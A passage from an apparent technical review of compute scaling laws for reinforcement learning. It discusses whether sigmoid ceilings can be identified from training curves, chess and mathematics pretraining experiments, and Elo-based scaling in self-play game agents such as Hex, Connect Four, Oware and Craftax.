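The last term shrinks to zero as training continues, and the loss settles at the sum of the first two. Subtracting this loss from 1 gives the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues use, with an asymptote of $1 - L_\infty - (N_0/N)^\alpha$ that is higher for larger models. Reinforcement learning can remove at most $\lambda(N)$ from the loss. Fits to the first 30% of training give a $\lambda(N)$ of 0.07 for the 3B model, 0.33 for the 32B and 0.31 for the 72B. Tan and colleagues leave this version in the appendix because several of its parts remain underdetermined.

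### Pretraining

Models of different sizes usually differ in how well pretraining has prepared them, so experiments like these cannot separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. Shen and colleagues chose chess because it let them control the whole process at low cost. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games from Lichess. The models use a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and reason by writing out possible sequences of moves.

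After pretraining, each model learned to imitate synthetic reasoning. To create it, Shen and colleagues sampled several continuations of a position from a pretrained model, merged those with the same first moves into a tree and wrote the tree out as text, followed by the best line. Reinforcement learning then used chess puzzles with a single correct solution. The model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise.

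They put four model sizes through reinforcement learning (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations. For each one they fitted a straight line to the puzzle score against the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, and then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predicted the line. The resulting law is

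$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N, T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in unseen human games, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of compute. The function $f$ gives the score at that reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase.

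Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 at the lowest reference compute and 0.99 at the highest. It predicted the score before reinforcement learning less well, so a checkpoint's loss on ordinary games was a better guide to its later puzzle score than its early puzzle score was. The gain per tenfold increase in compute depended mostly on the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and more weakly on model size. More pretraining therefore raised a model's score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and made it improve faster.

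A developer with a fixed compute budget has to weigh those benefits against the compute that pretraining uses. At small budgets, using nearly all the compute for pretraining gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning increased, from 5% to 32% in the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues also combined their law with a standard formula for pretraining loss and searched for the best split at many budgets, for models of up to 2 billion parameters. In that simulation, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

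The direction of this trend is more reliable than its size. The law is a straight-line approximation to the S-curve before it flattens, so it has no ceiling, whereas the pretraining formula allows for diminishing returns. The search could therefore overstate the value of reinforcement learning at large budgets. The flattening already shows on the easiest puzzles, where the strongest models scored close to the maximum and their fitted gains came out too small. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the law on medium-difficulty puzzles, and they caution that their chess numbers are not predictions for language models.

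They also checked the pattern on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints from one pretraining run of a 1-billion-parameter language model, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens. Each checkpoint went through the same imitation stage, followed by reinforcement learning on 24,900 problems. Lower pretraining loss again went with a higher score afterwards, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Because they used only one model size, they could not test how the law depends on size.

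Shen and colleagues had enough data to fit the full S-curve only for the 20-million-parameter chess model, where pretraining loss also predicted the asymptote.

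## Whether the ceiling can be identified from the training curve

A curve-fitting program returns a value for the asymptote $A$ even when the training run contains little information about it. Statisticians call a parameter identified if different values of it would produce visibly different data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for S-shaped curves in general, from epidemics to oil production. It shows that in some families of curves, two different ceilings produce exactly the same early data, so even perfect measurements could not distinguish them. In other families, the early data differ so little that ordinary measurement noise hides the difference, which the paper calls weak identifiability.

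Their analysis carries over to reinforcement learning because the log-sigmoid law is a standard logistic curve once the logarithm of compute takes the place of time:

$$R - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + e^{-B(\ln C - \ln C_{\text{mid}})}}$$

The exponent $B$ is the growth rate, $A - R_0$ is the limit, and $\ln C_{\text{mid}}$ is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

### What each stretch of the curve reveals

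Early in a run, when $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the term $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ is large and the 1 beside it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 gives

$$R - R_0 \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B = K\,C^B, \qquad K = \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^B}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $B$ and a height set by $K$. The data therefore determine $B$ and $K$, but any ceiling fits them if the midpoint shifts to keep $K$ the same. For example, with $B = 1.70$, one run might eventually gain 34.5 percentage points with its midpoint at 10,909 GPU-hours, and another might gain 69 points with its midpoint at about 16,400. After 1,000 GPU-hours, both have gained about 0.6 points, and their gains differ by less than 0.01 points.

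Late in a run, when $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the term $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ is small, and $1/(1+\epsilon)$ is close to $1-\epsilon$. Khatri and colleagues use this to show that the law turns into a power law:

$$R \approx R_0 + (A - R_0)\left(1 - \frac{C_{\text{mid}}^B}{C^B}\right) = A - \frac{D}{C^B}, \qquad D = (A - R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^B$$

Here $A$ appears on its own, as the level the curve approaches. Only late data can determine it precisely. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis of a similar growth model in which early observations were sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the limit. This reversed once the curve passed its inflection point.

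Most runs cover neither extreme, so the table shows how closely two curves with different ceilings can match over a realistic range. The first uses the published parameters of the 100,000 GPU-hour run ($A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$). The second uses invented parameters ($A = 0.80$, $B = 1.53$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 16{,}400$). Both start from an illustrative pass rate of 30%.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate if $A = 0.645$ | Pass rate if $A = 0.80$ |
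|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| 6,000 | 39.2% | 38.8% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 20,000 | 55.4% | 58.8% |
| 50,000 | 62.1% | 72.3% |
| 100,000 | 63.7% | 77.0% |
| No limit | 64.5% | 80.0% |

Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, the curves stay within 0.4 points of each other, about the sampling error of a single evaluation. The 100,000-hour run had only about six evaluations between 1,500 and 10,000 hours, too few to average out that error. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 hours would have no good reason to prefer either ceiling, although the two are 15 points apart.

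The uncertainty shrinks quickly once the run passes its midpoint. Suppose the log-sigmoid law is exactly right, the starting pass rate is known, and each evaluation carries an independent error of 0.4 points. The usual formula for least-squares fits then gives these standard errors for $A$ in the 100,000-hour run, depending on where the fit stops:

| Fit stops at (GPU-hours) | Multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of total gain made | Standard error of $A$ |
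|---|---|---|---|
| 10,800 | 1 | 50% | about 10 points |
| 21,600 | 2 | 76% | about 1.5 points |
| 50,000 | 4.6 | 93% | about 0.3 points |

These figures are minimums, because real pass rates also vary from step to step for reasons other than sampling. Khatri and colleagues compared single changes to their baseline in short runs. For a run with their standard parameters stopped at about 4,000 GPU-hours, the same calculation gives $A$ a standard error of roughly 3 points, which is more than the 2-point margin they use to decide whether two recipes have the same ceiling. The increase from 0.52 to 0.61 that they report for higher numerical precision is large enough to distinguish from this error, but smaller differences between short runs are not.

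People have often fitted S-curves too early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and Sandberg and colleagues plot a long series of later forecasts that also put the peak too soon. They also describe a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times higher. In their simulated epidemic, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real inflection point had passed. A researcher fitting a training curve halfway up should expect the same bias, with the slowdown appearing to begin near the latest data point.

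### The power law and the sigmoid on one run

Khatri and colleagues used the 100,000-hour run to test whether their choice of curve affected the estimated ceiling. They fitted the run with both the log-sigmoid law and the power law $A - D/C^B$ that researchers usually apply to pretraining. They ended each fit at 50,000 GPU-hours and tried two starting points.

| Data used (GPU-hours) | $A$ from the power law | $A$ from the sigmoid |
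|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The run levelled off near 0.65, much closer to the sigmoid's prediction than to the power law's. The power law gave the right ceiling only when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the high-compute part of the run, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 hours. They give this as one reason for preferring the sigmoid. They also point out that a pass rate is bounded, while a power law goes to minus infinity at low compute, and that reinforcement-learning runs have too few evaluations to discard most of the early ones.

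The power law failed because, as the derivation above shows, it describes the curve only well above the midpoint, which for this run was about 10,900 hours. At 5,000 hours, the power-law formula with the sigmoid's parameters gives a negative pass rate. To pass through such early points, the fit needs a much smaller exponent, which implies a slower approach to the ceiling and therefore a higher ceiling. So the test is good evidence against fitting a power law to a whole training run, but it doesn't show that the sigmoid has the right shape near the top, where the two formulas are almost the same.

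The sigmoid's stability is also less impressive than it looks, because both windows end at 50,000 hours. By then the run had made 93% of its fitted gain, and moving the start of a window changes little once the data near its end have fixed $A$. Moving the end would be a more informative test, but Khatri and colleagues do not report a fit to this run that stops at 10,000 or 20,000 hours.

The comparison was also uneven because the grid search for the sigmoid limited $A$ to between 0.45 and 0.80, while the power law could reach 1.0. If the data did not constrain the ceiling, the sigmoid fit could still have gone no higher than 0.80, which would have looked like a moderate estimate. The published fits for the larger runs range from 0.585 to 0.710, so the limits probably did no harm there. However, they make it harder to know how often the procedure would have failed on shorter or less stable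 runs.

The spread among the three repeat runs of the standard recipe measures how much chance affects the estimated ceiling when the formula stays the same. It doesn't test the formula itself. If the formula has the wrong shape, all three runs will give the wrong ceiling by about the same amount and still agree with each other. The small number of evaluations is also enough to estimate three parameters but gives little power to detect that a fourth is missing.

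Sandberg and colleagues argue that if early data do not determine the ceiling, fitting a family of curves that has a well-determined ceiling produces only "spurious certainty". The logistic curve assumes that growth slows in direct proportion to the progress already made, but many real processes slow down differently. As an extreme case, they construct a process that grows exponentially until it reaches half its limit and only then begins to slow. Such curves with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 follow exactly the same path until each reaches half of its own limit. They also draw curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then approach different limits, or the same limit at very different speeds.

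In the log-sigmoid law the missing freedom is easy to see. One exponent, $B$, controls both the climb and the approach to the ceiling. If the approach has its own exponent $b$, the late power law still gives a simple estimate of the ceiling from two pass rates measured one doubling of compute apart. Each doubling divides the remaining gap by $2^b$, so

$$A = R_2 + \frac{R_2 - R_1}{2^b - 1}$$

The fitted curve for the 100,000-hour run passes through 62.1% at 50,000 hours and 63.7% at 100,000. With $b = 1.70$, the value that fits the climb, the formula gives a ceiling of about 64.4%, close to the published figure. It gives 65.4% with $b = 1$ and 67.7% with $b = 0.5$. Because the run is so long, a wrong value of $b$ changes the estimated ceiling by only a few points. The same uncertainty about $b$ would change the estimate much more for a run that stopped while the pass rate was still gaining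 several points per doubling.

### A curve with no ceiling

Around its midpoint the log-sigmoid law is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Expanding it there gives

$$R \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{2} + \frac{B(A - R_0)}{4}\,\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}$$

The data in this stretch determine only a level and a slope, which are not enough to identify three unknown parameters. A run with a high ceiling and a gentle exponent can have the same slope as one with a low ceiling and a steep exponent, because the slope depends only on the product $B(A - R_0)$. For the 100,000-hour run, the best straight line stays within about a quarter of a percentage point of the sigmoid from half to twice the midpoint. Over a tenfold range centred on the midpoint, the error grows to about 0.9 points, which is large enough to detect with several evaluations.

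This is where the log-linear law comes from:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the fitted line crosses the starting score, and $B_{\text{lin}}$ is the gain for each fixed multiple of compute. The law has no asymptote, so it must eventually fail, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. But a run may end long before that matters.

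Shen and colleagues chose this law for their chess models because they judged that identifying the ceiling reliably requires runs long enough to reach saturation. They treat the law's slope as a local trend, valid over the compute they tested.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both the log-linear law and the sigmoid to the first 200 training steps of Qwen3-14B, then forecast steps 200 to 350. The curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Only the later steps showed that the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law while the mathematics-and-code run flattened. For the mathematics-and-code run, the log-linear law increasingly overpredicted the scores, and the sigmoid did better on two mathematics tests, the planning test ACPBench, and the average of all the tests.

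Little in the fit up to step 200 suggested this. The table shows the fitted ceilings, first with compute in GPU-hours and then in training steps. It also shows the share of variation each law explained ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit) when Cheng and colleagues used GPU-hours.

| Training data | Test | $A$ (GPU-hours) | $A$ (steps) | $R^2$, sigmoid | $R^2$, log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.975 |
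| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 0.361 | 0.379 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.942 | 0.920 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| Mathematics | ACPBench | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.861 | 0.851 |
| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.965 | 0.948 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 0.466 | 0.458 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2025 | 0.358 | 0.362 | 0.962 | 0.973 |
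| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 0.485 | 0.380 | 0.873 | 0.857 |
| Mathematics and code | ACPBench | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.926 | 0.934 |

The log-linear law fits better in three of the ten cases, even with one fewer free parameter. Cheng and colleagues could not have used goodness of fit up to step 200 to identify which run was about to flatten.

Two of the fitted ceilings are exactly 1.000, the highest value the search allowed. For the mathematics-only model on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the score had risen only from 29.4% to 35.3%, and the fit placed the midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. This is the early limit, where the data determine $B$ and $K$ but the program can pair almost any ceiling with a suitably distant midpoint. Cheng and colleagues call the midpoint in the step-based version of this fit weakly identified. The failure is visible because they let $A$ go up to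 1, and it might not have been if the grid had stopped at 0.80.

The two columns for $A$ provide another check. Cheng and colleagues note that in their runs the logarithm of GPU-hours is roughly a linear function of the logarithm of steps. If the relationship were exactly linear, switching units would change $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ but not $A$, because $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ would only acquire a different exponent. Most of the ceilings move by less than 3 points, but the mathematics-and-code model's ceiling on LiveCodeBench drops from 48.5% to 38.0%. The change of units therefore reduces the estimated maximum gain over the starting score of 29.4% by more than half.

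### Why both curves fit

Most of this work treats the log-sigmoid law as a convenient description. Cheng and colleagues also tried to derive it from the simplified model behind their coverage results, in which the language model picks a strategy from a fixed library and then uses it to write an answer. For the scaling result, they assume one training problem and use training time as a proxy for compute. They measure time from the point when the answer-writing stage has stopped changing, so all further improvement comes from choosing a valid strategy more often.

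Let the probability of choosing a valid strategy rise from $a$ to $b$ over a stretch of training. They prove that the log-sigmoid and log-linear laws each have parameters for which the error in the predicted score is at most of order $(b-a)^2$. Halving $b-a$ therefore cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter. In the main text they say the bounds stay under 1% for rises of up to 30 percentage points, but in the appendix they give bounds of about 4.9% for the log-sigmoid law and 1.75% for the log-linear law when the probability rises from 65% to 95%. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may be smaller.

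The theorem supports using either law to describe a short stretch of training. It gives no support for reading $A$ as the place where training ends, and Cheng and colleagues say that the fitted upper level need not equal the limiting reward. Their equations make it possible to see how far apart the two can be. When the KL penalty is negligible, the compute needed to raise the valid-strategy probability from a starting value $p$ to $u$ is proportional to $H(u) - H(p)$, where

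$$H(u) = \frac{2u - 1}{u(1-u)} + 2\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The pass rate on the training problem equals $u$, and its true ceiling is 100%. Suppose it starts at 10%. Reaching 30%, 50% and 70% takes 9.7, 13.3 and 16.9 units of compute. A log-sigmoid curve with $R_0$ fixed at 10% passes exactly through all three points, but its ceiling is an impossible 129%. The same kind of curve through the points at 70%, 90% and 95% (16.9, 26.6 and 38.1 units) has a ceiling of 97%. Neither calculation includes noise, so the errors come entirely from the shape of the curve.

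The shape differs most near the top. As $u$ approaches 1, $H(u)$ grows like $1/(1-u)$, so the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/C$, however steep the earlier rise was. This corresponds to $b = 1$ in the formula for two readings a doubling apart, and it's one reason to take the higher estimates seriously. But the model is far simpler than a language model, and the exponent on problems other than the training problem depends on how similar the two problems are, so this is a reason to test $b$ rather than set it to 1.

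### Averages over many problems

An average over many problems can also be S-shaped when learning on each problem is not. EdgeBench, published in July 2026, attributes its S-shape to averaging over many tasks. Suppose a model fails each problem until training reaches some threshold of compute, and solves it from then on. The pass rate at compute $C$ is then the share of problems whose thresholds lie below $C$. If the logarithms of the thresholds cluster symmetrically around a typical value, the average rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If the logarithms follow a logistic distribution, the average follows the log-sigmoid law exactly. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the median threshold, a larger $B$ means the thresholds are closer together, and $A - R_0$ is the share of problems that the model can learn at all.

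Under this interpretation, a fitted ceiling depends on the assumption that the thresholds of problems the model hasn't learned yet mirror those of the problems it learned early, which need not be true. If a validation set contained a second group of harder problems with thresholds fifty times higher, the pass rate would level off for a while and then start to rise again.

Suppose the published curve for the 100,000-hour run had a second group worth 10 percentage points, with the same exponent and a midpoint of 500,000 GPU-hours. That group would add 0.2 points at 50,000 hours and 0.6 at 100,000. The real ceiling would be 74.5%, but a sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours would return about 64.5%. A hidden second group would raise $A$ when the fit is extended to the entire run, and $A$ did rise slightly when Khatri and colleagues did this. But the rise is well within their error margin,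 so it is hardly evidence for a second group.

Sandberg and colleagues make the same argument about the spread of new technology. Enthusiasts adopt a product first, and if they behave differently from everyone else, early sales give no information about how many others will eventually buy it. In reinforcement learning, the early improvement comes largely from problems the model could already solve some of the time, while the ceiling depends on the problems it initially could not solve.

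### Runs and reports that would identify the ceiling

The most direct remedy is a longer run. If the log-sigmoid law holds, a run that reaches about five times its midpoint determines $A$ to within a fraction of a percentage point. But the researcher has to estimate the midpoint from the same fit, and an early fit tends to place it too close to the compute already used. A better rule is to stop when the measured pass rate gains so little over the last doubling of compute that the estimate of $A$ barely changes as $b$ varies from 0.5 to 2. For the 100,000-hour run, varying $b$ this way gives ceilings from about 64.3% to 67.7%. Reporting the ceiling as this range would be honest, and the range would narrow as the run got longer.

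Researchers could also show how the estimate changes as data accumulate by refitting the curve after the run finishes, using only the data up to one midpoint, then two, then four, and publishing $A$ for each. If the values settle early, a short run would have been enough to estimate it. If they climb steadily, the last one is probably still too low. This requires no additional training, since every evaluation already exists, and it would show whether the forecasts succeeded only because most of the gain had already been made. Khatri and colleagues have released code for fitting their curves, so the main thing missing is the raw series of pass rates.

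Reports should be equally open about the choice of formula. A report could fit the log-sigmoid law, a version with a separate exponent for the approach to the ceiling, and the log-linear law, then state how far their predictions differ at ten times the compute used. The search for $A$ should extend to 1, and the report should note any fit that ends up at that limit. Refitting with steps in place of GPU-hours is another easy check, as the LiveCodeBench case shows.

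Pass rates for individual problems would help most in checking for a hidden second rise. At a plateau of 64.5%, the missing 35.5% could come from problems the model never solves or from problems it solves occasionally. If some of those pass rates are still rising slowly while the average looks flat, the fitted $A$ is too low. If none has changed over a long stretch of training, that supports the ceiling, though a problem the model has never solved can look the same as one it is about to learn. Sixteen answers per problem are too few to detect a success rate of one in a thousand, so the unsolved problems would need many more samples.

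## Compute scaling in self-play game agents

Before reasoning models existed, researchers measured how reinforcement-learning performance changed with compute in programs that learn board games by self-play (playing against themselves). Other software can already play perfectly on small boards, so the researchers knew the best possible performance there. They also measured performance on a scale with no fixed maximum, which makes it possible to see how a score can flatten while ability keeps growing.

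### Self-play and the Elo scale

The standard method is AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. A tree search then uses the network to examine possible continuations and chooses stronger moves than the network suggests on its own. The program plays complete games against itself, and the network is trained to predict the search's choices and the games' results. Each improvement to the network strengthens the search that produces the next round of training data. The program starts with random play and uses no human games.

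A win rate depends on the opponent, so researchers convert results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected score of player $i$ against player $j$, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the ratings. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% expected score. Only differences matter, so adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. The system assumes that a player who usually beats a second player, who in turn usually beats a third, will also beat the third. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption, and Elo ratings for it are meaningless.

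### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Training them all took about 500 GPU-hours. He stopped at 9×9 because that was the largest board on which MoHex, an existing program, plays perfectly. He set perfect play at 0 Elo, so weaker agents have negative ratings.

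For each board, he took the highest rating that any agent had reached at each amount of compute. These frontiers start flat at the level of random play, climb in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and go flat again at 0. On the climb, with $n$ for the width of the board and $C$ for compute in floating-point operations, his fit is

$$\text{Elo} = 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

Every tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo, whatever the size of the board. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by $10^{430/510}$, or about 7. The formula assumes the same slope for all boards, so the evidence for a common rate is how well the formula fits the data. Fits to the smaller boards also predicted the frontiers on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as the fits included more boards.

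The straight line describes the best of many Hex agents. Each run followed an S-curve and levelled off, but the frontier kept rising because other agents overtook the ones that had levelled off. This makes it risky to compare the Hex line with the 100,000 GPU-hour run of Khatri and colleagues, which trained a single model of fixed size. That run would correspond to one S-curve in the Hex data, and its plateau would not mean that the frontier had stopped rising.

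Search during play could replace some of the training. For each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent needed about one-fifteenth as much compute for search to keep the same rating, until the search was down to a single position.

Jones says that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, but his fit gives a slightly higher figure. Doubling compute adds $510 \times \log_{10} 2$, or about 154 Elo, for an expected score of 71%, or 70% with his rounded slope of 500. An agent would need only about 1.7 times its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of its games. To check that the ratings did not depend on the mix of opponents, Jones also rated every agent by its games against one top player. The results were noisier and gave a slope of 600, which corresponds to an expected score of 74%.

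Jones compares Hex with a simpler model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws $n$ numbers and the other draws $m$, each of the $n + m$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability $n/(n+m)$. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent therefore wins exactly two-thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general form for any task with continuous scores: the best of $n$ independent attempts is rated $400 \log_{10}(n/m)$ Elo higher than the best of $m$. Jones speculated that Hex agents might work the same way, each with a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but he acknowledged that the match could be a coincidence. The fitted slope for Hex is 510, well above the model's 400, and agents for other games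 have much lower slopes.

### Connect Four, Pentago and games where larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five tokens. They trained each configuration six times. Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and flattened near perfect play. They confirmed that play was near perfect using a perfect solver for Connect Four and a nearly perfect opponent for Pentago. The slopes were much lower than for Hex, and they do not know why. The cause could be the games or the networks, since they varied only network width while Jones also varied depth.

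The table gives the slope for each game, the slope divided by 400, and the expected score for an agent with twice its opponent's compute. It also includes results for Oware, a game of capturing seeds.

| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Slope ÷ 400 | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 1.28 | 71% |
| Random-number model | 400 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
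| Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 56% |

Neumann and Gros also trained networks of different sizes for a fixed 10,000 steps, long enough for their ratings to approach a limit. In Connect Four and Pentago, that limit rose by about 350 Elo for every tenfold increase in parameters. Combining the two trends shows that the best network size grows about fourfold when the compute budget grows tenfold. On this evidence, training until the ratings converge is useful for measuring a ceiling but uses compute inefficiently, because a larger network stopped long before convergence would reach a higher rating with the same compute.

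In Oware, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. A larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the problem had to be in training. Neumann and Gros first suspected the input format, which was a list of whole numbers, whereas the other games used zeros and ones.

Two years later, Neumann and Gros (2024) proposed a different explanation in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They counted how often each position came up in self-play. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item appears in proportion to $1/n^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. The pattern arises because every game begins from the same position and then branches, so early positions recur far more often than late ones. The networks predicted the outcome best from the most common positions, even though those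 are the hardest for a conventional search to evaluate.

In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, so many games end in the same few positions, and these late positions are among the most common. Playing strength in both games rose with network size and then fell. The peak in Oware was below perfect play, since agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

The largest Oware network at first got better at judging early positions, then got worse, while its judgement of late positions kept improving. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the network retains what it learned about endings but forgets openings, because the value of an early position keeps shifting as the players improve, whereas a late position is already decided. Openings matter more, since even an unguided search can find the right move near the end. Removing the late positions from training did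 not fix the problem. Whatever the cause, the Oware result is a clear case of a score that stops rising well below what the network could achieve.

### From Elo to the log-sigmoid law

The straight lines in these studies and the saturating curves for reasoning models can describe the same kind of progress. Suppose an agent gains $a$ Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, and a fixed opponent has the rating that the agent reaches at compute $C_0$. The agent's lead is then $a \log_{10}(C/C_0)$. Putting this into the Elo formula gives

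$$E(C) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(a/400)\log_{10}(C/C_0)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (C_0/C)^{a/400}}$$

This is the log-sigmoid law with $R_0 = 0$, $A = 1$, $C_{\text{mid}} = C_0$ and $B = a/400$. Neumann and Gros use the same expression for games between two agents, with the opponent's compute in place of $C_0$.

For example, take the Hex slope of 510, which gives $B = 1.275$, and suppose that the board is large enough that the agent stays far from perfect play. The first opponent is as strong as the agent is at $C_0$, and the second is as strong as the agent is at $100\,C_0$.

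| Agent's compute | Elo lead over first opponent | Score against first opponent | Score against second opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\,C_0$ | −510 | 5.0% | 0.01% |
| $C_0$ | 0 | 50% | 0.3% |
| $10\,C_0$ | 510 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| $100\,C_0$ | 1,020 | 99.7% | 50% |
| $1{,}000\,C_0$ | 1,530 | 99.99% | 95.0% |

Measured only against the first opponent, the agent appears to almost stop improving at $10\,C_0$, because the next hundredfold increase in compute adds just 5 points. With that same increase, it gains 1,020 Elo and goes from losing nearly every game against the second opponent to winning nearly every one.

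A pass rate works similarly if each problem is treated as an opponent with a fixed rating. This derivation always gives a ceiling of 100%, but Khatri and colleagues estimated 64.5% for their longest run. The Elo formula can produce a lower ceiling if some problems stay out of the model's reach however strong it becomes on the rest, in which case $A$ measures the share of problems it can ever solve. Alternatively, the model's strength may stop growing, as it did for each Hex agent. If all the problems were equally hard, a plateau of 64.5% would mean that the model had stalled about 104 Elo above them. Pass rates on individual problems would help distinguish these cases, since a stalled model should still solve most problems some of the time.

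Machine-learning researchers can often choose between bounded and unbounded measures. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) describe one software engineer who checks an AI system's work every few hours and cares how often it is right, which cannot exceed 100%. Another wants the system to handle ever longer tasks at an acceptable error rate, and task length has no obvious limit. The paper proves that on any bounded measure that never falls with compute, the gap between two developers eventually closes, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. If Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, the Elo gap keeps widening.

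The bounded measure can also hide important improvements. In the Hex example, each tenfold increase in compute eventually cuts the agent's losses to the first opponent by a factor of about 19. The reduction soon becomes too small to see on a percentage scale, but it could matter if each loss had serious consequences.

### Starpilot and Craftax

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied Elo to tasks with no opponent. They trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game in which the agent explores, fights enemies and descends into a dungeon. Both games generate new levels automatically. The usual measure in such games is mean return, the average total reward per episode. It can rise unevenly because the designers chose the rewards by hand, and an agent may learn a great deal before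 it earns the next one.

To get Elo ratings, they ran every agent on 1,024 held-out levels. In each pair, the agent with the higher return on a level won that match, and equal returns counted as a draw. They set random play at 0, fitted a log-linear law to the best ratings for budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations, and then tested its predictions with up to 100 times more compute.

| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Predicted at $10^{18}$ | Best at $10^{18}$ | Predicted at $10^{19}$ | Achieved at $10^{19}$ |
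|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 241 | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 224 | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

In both games, a law fitted to mean return extrapolated much less well than one fitted to Elo, and in Craftax it did not fit the smaller runs either. The Elo predictions for the largest budget were still about 80 points too high in both games. When Zheng and colleagues used the model size that their laws prescribed at both budgets, the last tenfold increase in budget added about 120 Elo in Craftax, a little over half the fitted rate. Growth may be starting to slow, or the settings for the largest run may have been less than ideal, and one run at that scale is not enough to tell which. That run still reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it used 135 billion frames of experience and the earlier agent used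 4 billion.

The smooth trend also hid a reversal in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ operations, lost to it at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and was ahead again by $10^{15}$. Around that point, the agents were learning to enter the dungeon, which gives more reward than fighting, and they stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that extra capacity was of little use while the agents were replacing one skill with another, and that the smaller model benefited from seeing more data for the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

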